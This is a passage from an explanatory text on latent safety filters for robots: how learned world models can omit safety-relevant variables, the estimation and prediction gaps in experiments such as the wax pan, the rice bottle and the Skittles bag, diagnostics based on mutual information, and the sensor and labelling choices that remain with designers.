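The factor e^(βwc) appears in every term and cancels, so w does not affect the choices. The listed features can therefore explain the choices perfectly, and β can be as high as the robot ever records, so the robot has no reason to request feature traces. The robot can't learn a constraint from the demonstrations either, because no demonstrator detours around a child who is not there.

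The variance test would not reveal the gap even if the feature were added to the list. With no child in any demonstration, the feature's variance would be zero, and low variance counts in this test as a sign that people were controlling the feature carefully.

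## Missing variables in learned state representations

Most of the methods discussed so far start from variables that people have chosen. The alternative is to record data from cameras and other sensors and let a neural network learn its own description of the state. Learned descriptions help with some hazards that engineers could hardly express in hand-chosen variables, but they can also omit relevant information, and these omissions are harder to find.

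### How a latent safety filter works

Suppose a robot has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. To write a safety rule for this by hand, engineers would need variables for the shape of the bag and the position of every sweet, and a model of how they all move. A *latent safety filter* learns substitutes for these from recordings:

1. An *encoder* turns the sensor data into a latent state z, a long list of numbers to which nobody has assigned meanings.
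2. A *dynamics model* predicts the next latent state, z′, from z and an action. Together with the encoder, it forms a *latent world model*.
3. A *failure classifier* gives each latent state a score ℓ(z), which is negative if the state looks like the images that people have labelled as failures.
4. A *safety value* V(z) extends this score into the future:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), the highest V(z′) that any action can reach}.

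V is negative if the robot has already failed or can no longer avoid failing. For example, suppose ℓ is −1 for a spill and +1 for everything else. Just after the robot has yanked the bag up by its closed end, ℓ is +1 because the sweets are still inside. But if every available action now leads to a spill, V is already −1. While the bag is lying on the table, V is +1 because the robot can leave it there. The filter compares the value V would have after the proposed action with a small threshold, so it blocks the yank and substitutes the action with the highest V.

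The robot learns V by trial and error inside the world model, so it does not have to spill real sweets on every attempt.

### Spills and toppled blocks

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) introduced these filters in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* and first tested one on a problem with a known answer. A simulated car had to avoid an obstacle, starting from 250 states in which a collision was avoidable. The filter using images kept the car safe for 240 of these states, and a filter given the car's true position and heading did so for 246.

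They then simulated an arm lifting a green block from between two red ones. The arm was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, a rule that a minimum distance cannot express. Without the filter, the arm toppled a block in 36% of 50 attempts. With the filter, it toppled one in 20%, and successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%. In one 28-step sequence, V became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, whereas the failure classifier flagged only the last image, in which they had fallen.

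The hardware test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data were 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills, and people labelled the images that showed a spill. To give the filter something to correct, the researchers trained a lifting program on demonstrations that picked the bag up by its closed end. This program spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs on its own and in four of 15 with the filter. In three of those four runs, it spilled a single sweet. The filter did not noticeably hinder a better program, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

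An abrupt switch to a backup action can also stop a robot from finishing its task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, built a version that changes the proposed action only as much as necessary, which raised the share of tasks completed safely from 38% to 80%. They state that the method assumes the sensor data are enough to identify a failure. This is true for a spill of sweets on a table, but not for many other hazards.

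### What the encoder keeps

Even when the sensors record a hazard, the encoder may discard it, as the planner's encoder discarded the block in the maze. What survives depends largely on what the network learns to predict. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey, compare several families of model, including these:

| What the model predicts | What may go wrong |
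|---|---|
| Rewards and values for a task | It omits facts that matter for safety but not for the task |
| Future images or video | Realistic pictures conceal physical errors |
| Objects, paths and occupied space | It misses rare or hidden objects |
| Compact latent states | Hazards merge with harmless states, or are hard to find in the numbers |

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) adds that a learned state may keep features that are easy to predict and discard features needed for planning.

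The robot's available actions can also affect which variables its learned state includes. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) describes a network trained on images of a moving triangle, partly by predicting which action connects two images. When the actions controlled only the triangle's position, the latent state kept the position but lost the direction the triangle pointed. It kept both when the actions also controlled rotation. A warehouse cart trained this way might therefore leave a child out of its state, because it does not control the child's movements, although the experiment did not test such a case.

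*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) found that models trained on images struggled to recover velocity in simple simulated control tasks. Supplying velocity directly improved their predictions, but these were still worse than those of models given the full physical state. The experiments also showed that a system can perform its task well with an inaccurate model of how its surroundings behave, so task success is weak evidence that the state is complete.

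### Estimation gaps

Better training cannot recover information that the sensors never recorded. Kim and colleagues divide the resulting problems into two kinds. In an *estimation gap*, the observations are not enough to determine whether the system is violating a safety constraint now. In a *prediction gap*, they are enough to detect a failure once it has happened but not to predict it reliably.

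A learned state is worse than a hand-chosen one in one respect. If engineers list temperature as a variable but cannot measure it, they at least know that its value is unknown. A network that learns its state from ordinary images may not represent temperature at all, in which case it cannot represent uncertainty about temperature either.

To create an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax counted as overheated above 72 °C. The arm's ordinary program left the pan where it was, so the filter had to lift it before the wax overheated. One filter used only a colour camera, and another also used an infrared camera, which measures heat. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the colour-only filter lifted it three times and failed the other 17 (85%).

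The camera-only filter failed mainly because the backup action it had learned usually left the pan on the hotplate, not because it reacted too late. On average, it intervened at an infrared reading equivalent to about 69 °C, although the temperature varied widely from trial to trial. When Kim and colleagues gave the camera-only world model a recorded sequence in which the arm lifted the pan, the model wrongly predicted that lifting would cause overheating. A filter can thus detect danger and still choose the wrong response if its state description does not connect the action with the hidden quantity.

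In one simulation, a vehicle starts on a hot area and has to leave before it overheats, but burn marks appear in the camera images only after it has left. The camera-only filter learned to avoid images of burn marks, so it kept the vehicle on the hot area while the temperature continued to rise. When it also received infrared images, the filter learned to drive the vehicle off quickly.

### Prediction gaps

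For the prediction gap, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. A camera can show rice on the plate, but not whether any is in the bottle. The full and empty bottles therefore share a fiber, which is contaminated for tilting.

Kim and colleagues ran 50 trials with a full bottle and no intervention. Before each *action chunk*, a planned series of movements lasting about a second, the world model estimated the probability of a spill. For more than half of the chunks that caused a spill, the camera-only model gave a probability below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

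### Measuring what the observations reveal

To find an estimation gap before using a robot, Kim and colleagues measure the *mutual information* between an observation X and a safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the safety label before looking at the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing I(Y; X) by H(Y) gives a score from 0, if the observation gives no information about the label, to 1, if it completely determines the label.

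H(Y | X) is hard to calculate directly. Kim and colleagues instead train a simple classifier on the encoder's output and measure its average error in the same units. This error cannot be smaller than H(Y | X), so subtracting it from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. For the wax, the results were:

| Measure | Colour camera | Infrared camera |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 |
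| Balanced accuracy | 0.626 | 0.983 |
| Normalised information | 0.221 | 0.801 |

An accuracy of 0.870 can mean very little when failures are rare. If 13 of every 100 images show overheated wax, a program that labels every image safe is right 87% of the time, but its answers contain no information about the wax, so its normalised information would be zero.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe images, also exposes the problem. Calling every image safe would score 0.5, so the camera's 0.626 is only a quarter of the way from 0.5 to a perfect 1. The information measure is therefore easier to justify over plain accuracy than over balanced accuracy.

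A low information score could mean that the sensor did not record the relevant quantity, that the encoder discarded it, or that the classifier is too simple to extract it. The wax scores also come from a small test set, a tenth of 40 recordings.

For the rice, the camera scored 0.962, because a spill is obvious once it has happened. This measure therefore missed the prediction gap, and detecting it needs a different test. Kim and colleagues gave each world model a short history, had it predict 16 steps ahead, and compared the predicted safety labels with the real ones. The camera-only model was right 98.2% of the time and the model with touch 98.5%. When the two disagreed, the camera-only model was right in 25% of cases and the model with touch in 75%. As in the maze, a good average hid the cases that depended on the missing variable.

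### Extra sensors in training and extra caution in use

One remedy for an estimation gap is to use the extra sensor only in training. Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. The filter based on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the colour camera.

This did not make temperature visible to the camera. The new encoder's normalised information was 0.15, no better than before. The model seems to have learned that lifting a pan cools it, but not how to estimate the pan's temperature. Its filter intervened at widely varying temperatures, averaging about 67 °C, whereas the filter with infrared intervened consistently at about 71 °C. The new filter therefore makes unnecessary early lifts. The method also requires somebody to suspect that temperature matters and to fit an infrared camera during training.

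Conformal calibration addressed the prediction gap by setting the highest predicted spill probability each filter would tolerate, with the aim of letting through at most about 12% of spills. The camera-only model had underestimated so many spills that its filter had to refuse any action chunk with a predicted probability of 2% or more. For the model with touch, the limit was 24%. Calibration made the two filters about equally safe, with each allowing 14% of full bottles to spill, but the camera-only filter allowed only 18% of harmless pours from an empty bottle, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

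Other methods adjust caution during use. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) reports that allowing for bad outcomes in the latent space improved safety even when the only uncertainty came from limited observations and an approximate model. Neither approach supplies the missing variable. Images of a full bottle and an empty one can match the predictions equally well until the first grains fall, so prediction errors would give no warning.

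### Setting constraints at run time

The filters above protect against whatever failure people labelled before training. If users could add constraints afterwards, they might be able to fix an omission themselves.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of an unwanted outcome, such as sweets in a particular part of a table. A filter then keeps the current latent state from becoming too similar to the image's latent state. During training, any recorded image can serve as the constraint, so one filter learns to handle many constraints. For a real sweeping task, the researchers also trained separate filters, each for one region. The *AnySafe* filter could protect a region between two of these, which none of the separate filters recognised as unsafe.

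In a simulated driving task, a filter that compared raw latent states for similarity misclassified 48% of unsafe states as safe. Agrawal and colleagues reduced this to 8% by training an extra network, called a projector, to make similarity reflect the distance between positions, having chosen position by hand as the property that mattered. When they also used the projector's output as the filter's input, the share of safe starting states from which the filter kept the car safe fell from 92% to 50%. The projector had discarded the car's heading, which does not affect the car's current distance from an obstacle but does affect whether the car will hit it.

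The method also handles only the kinds of constraint images found in its training data, so it could not be expected to protect a child if no training image contained one. The projector also needs detailed labels.

Language is a more convenient way to state a constraint. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that accepts instructions such as "avoid the wine bottle". They tested it in simulation on an arm that moved an object or wiped a table:

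| | Moving an object | Wiping a table |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions without a filter | 76% | 84% |
| Collisions with the filter, using cameras | 46% | 72% |
| Collisions with the filter, using true positions | 46% | 48% |
| Task success without a filter | 100% | 62% |
| Task success with the filter, using cameras | 40% | 6% |

In a separate test, replacing the objects with ones absent from the filter's training data raised collisions with the named obstacle from 26% to 52% in the first task and from 38% to 56% in the second. The filter did respond to the wording, since it let the arm touch unnamed objects much more often than named ones.

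Tabbara and colleagues attribute the poor performance mainly to missing depth information. When the arm and an obstacle overlap in the main camera's view, the image does not show whether they are touching or one is behind the other. This estimation gap cannot explain all of it, because giving the filter true positions did not reduce collisions in the first task. The filter also covers only the types of constraint it was trained on, such as avoiding an object or grasping a particular block.

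Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether general AI models could label failures from images, so that people might not have to. Of 11 models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy. It recognised 95.2% of safe scenes but only 56.4% of failures, so they trained their filter on hand-written distance measures instead. Newer models may do better, but a model that works only from the image would still have trouble with depth.

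An instruction also cannot supply information that the state lacks. Telling the camera-only cooking robot not to overheat the wax would not give it a way to measure the wax's temperature.

### What people still choose

If the designers of the warehouse cart replaced their list of variables with a camera and a latent world model, they would still have to choose the sensors. If the camera faced forward, the latent state would contain nothing about the height of the load behind it, and the cart could still tip over.

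The failure labels can also leave out hazards. The people who labelled the Skittles images looked for spilled sweets, so if the robot had crushed the sweets inside the bag, those images would have counted as safe.

Designers also choose the training data. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a filter can protect only against outcomes its world model can predict, so the data must include some unsafe behaviour. Designers can easily spill sweets 150 times, but they would need dummies or simulations to collect data on a cart hitting children, and they would do so only if they had already thought of that hazard.

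Gaps in the training data can also have less obvious effects. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the simulated car's world model without any right turns, the filter erred on the side of caution, classing states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. The Skittles filter made a more dangerous error. It still prevented spills when the colour of the bag or the background changed, but failed with bags of M&M's, which were stiffer. The researchers suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the dynamics model had not learned how they would move. The training data contained only Skittles bags, so it provided little information about how stiffness affects a spill.

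A warehouse manager could check the cart's short list, but the latent state in the Skittles experiment consisted of 98,304 unlabelled numbers. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise warn in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that this can make objectives less complete, because people who do not know what a learned model can represent may not know how to state everything they want. They also see a possible advantage in general-purpose models, which may represent side effects that users never considered and that a planner could then try to avoid.

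The diagnostics also depend on human foresight. Kim and colleagues' information measure requires a safety label Y, and their prediction test compares predicted labels with real ones. They could find the wax robot's gap because they had already identified overheating as a harm and fitted an infrared camera to label it. Suppose the wax also gave off a toxic vapour below 72 °C. If nobody had labelled exposure to it, the infrared filter would still score well on both tests while the robot filled the room with vapour. The overlap also depends on labels. The β test does not, but it requires a person to notice the harm and react.
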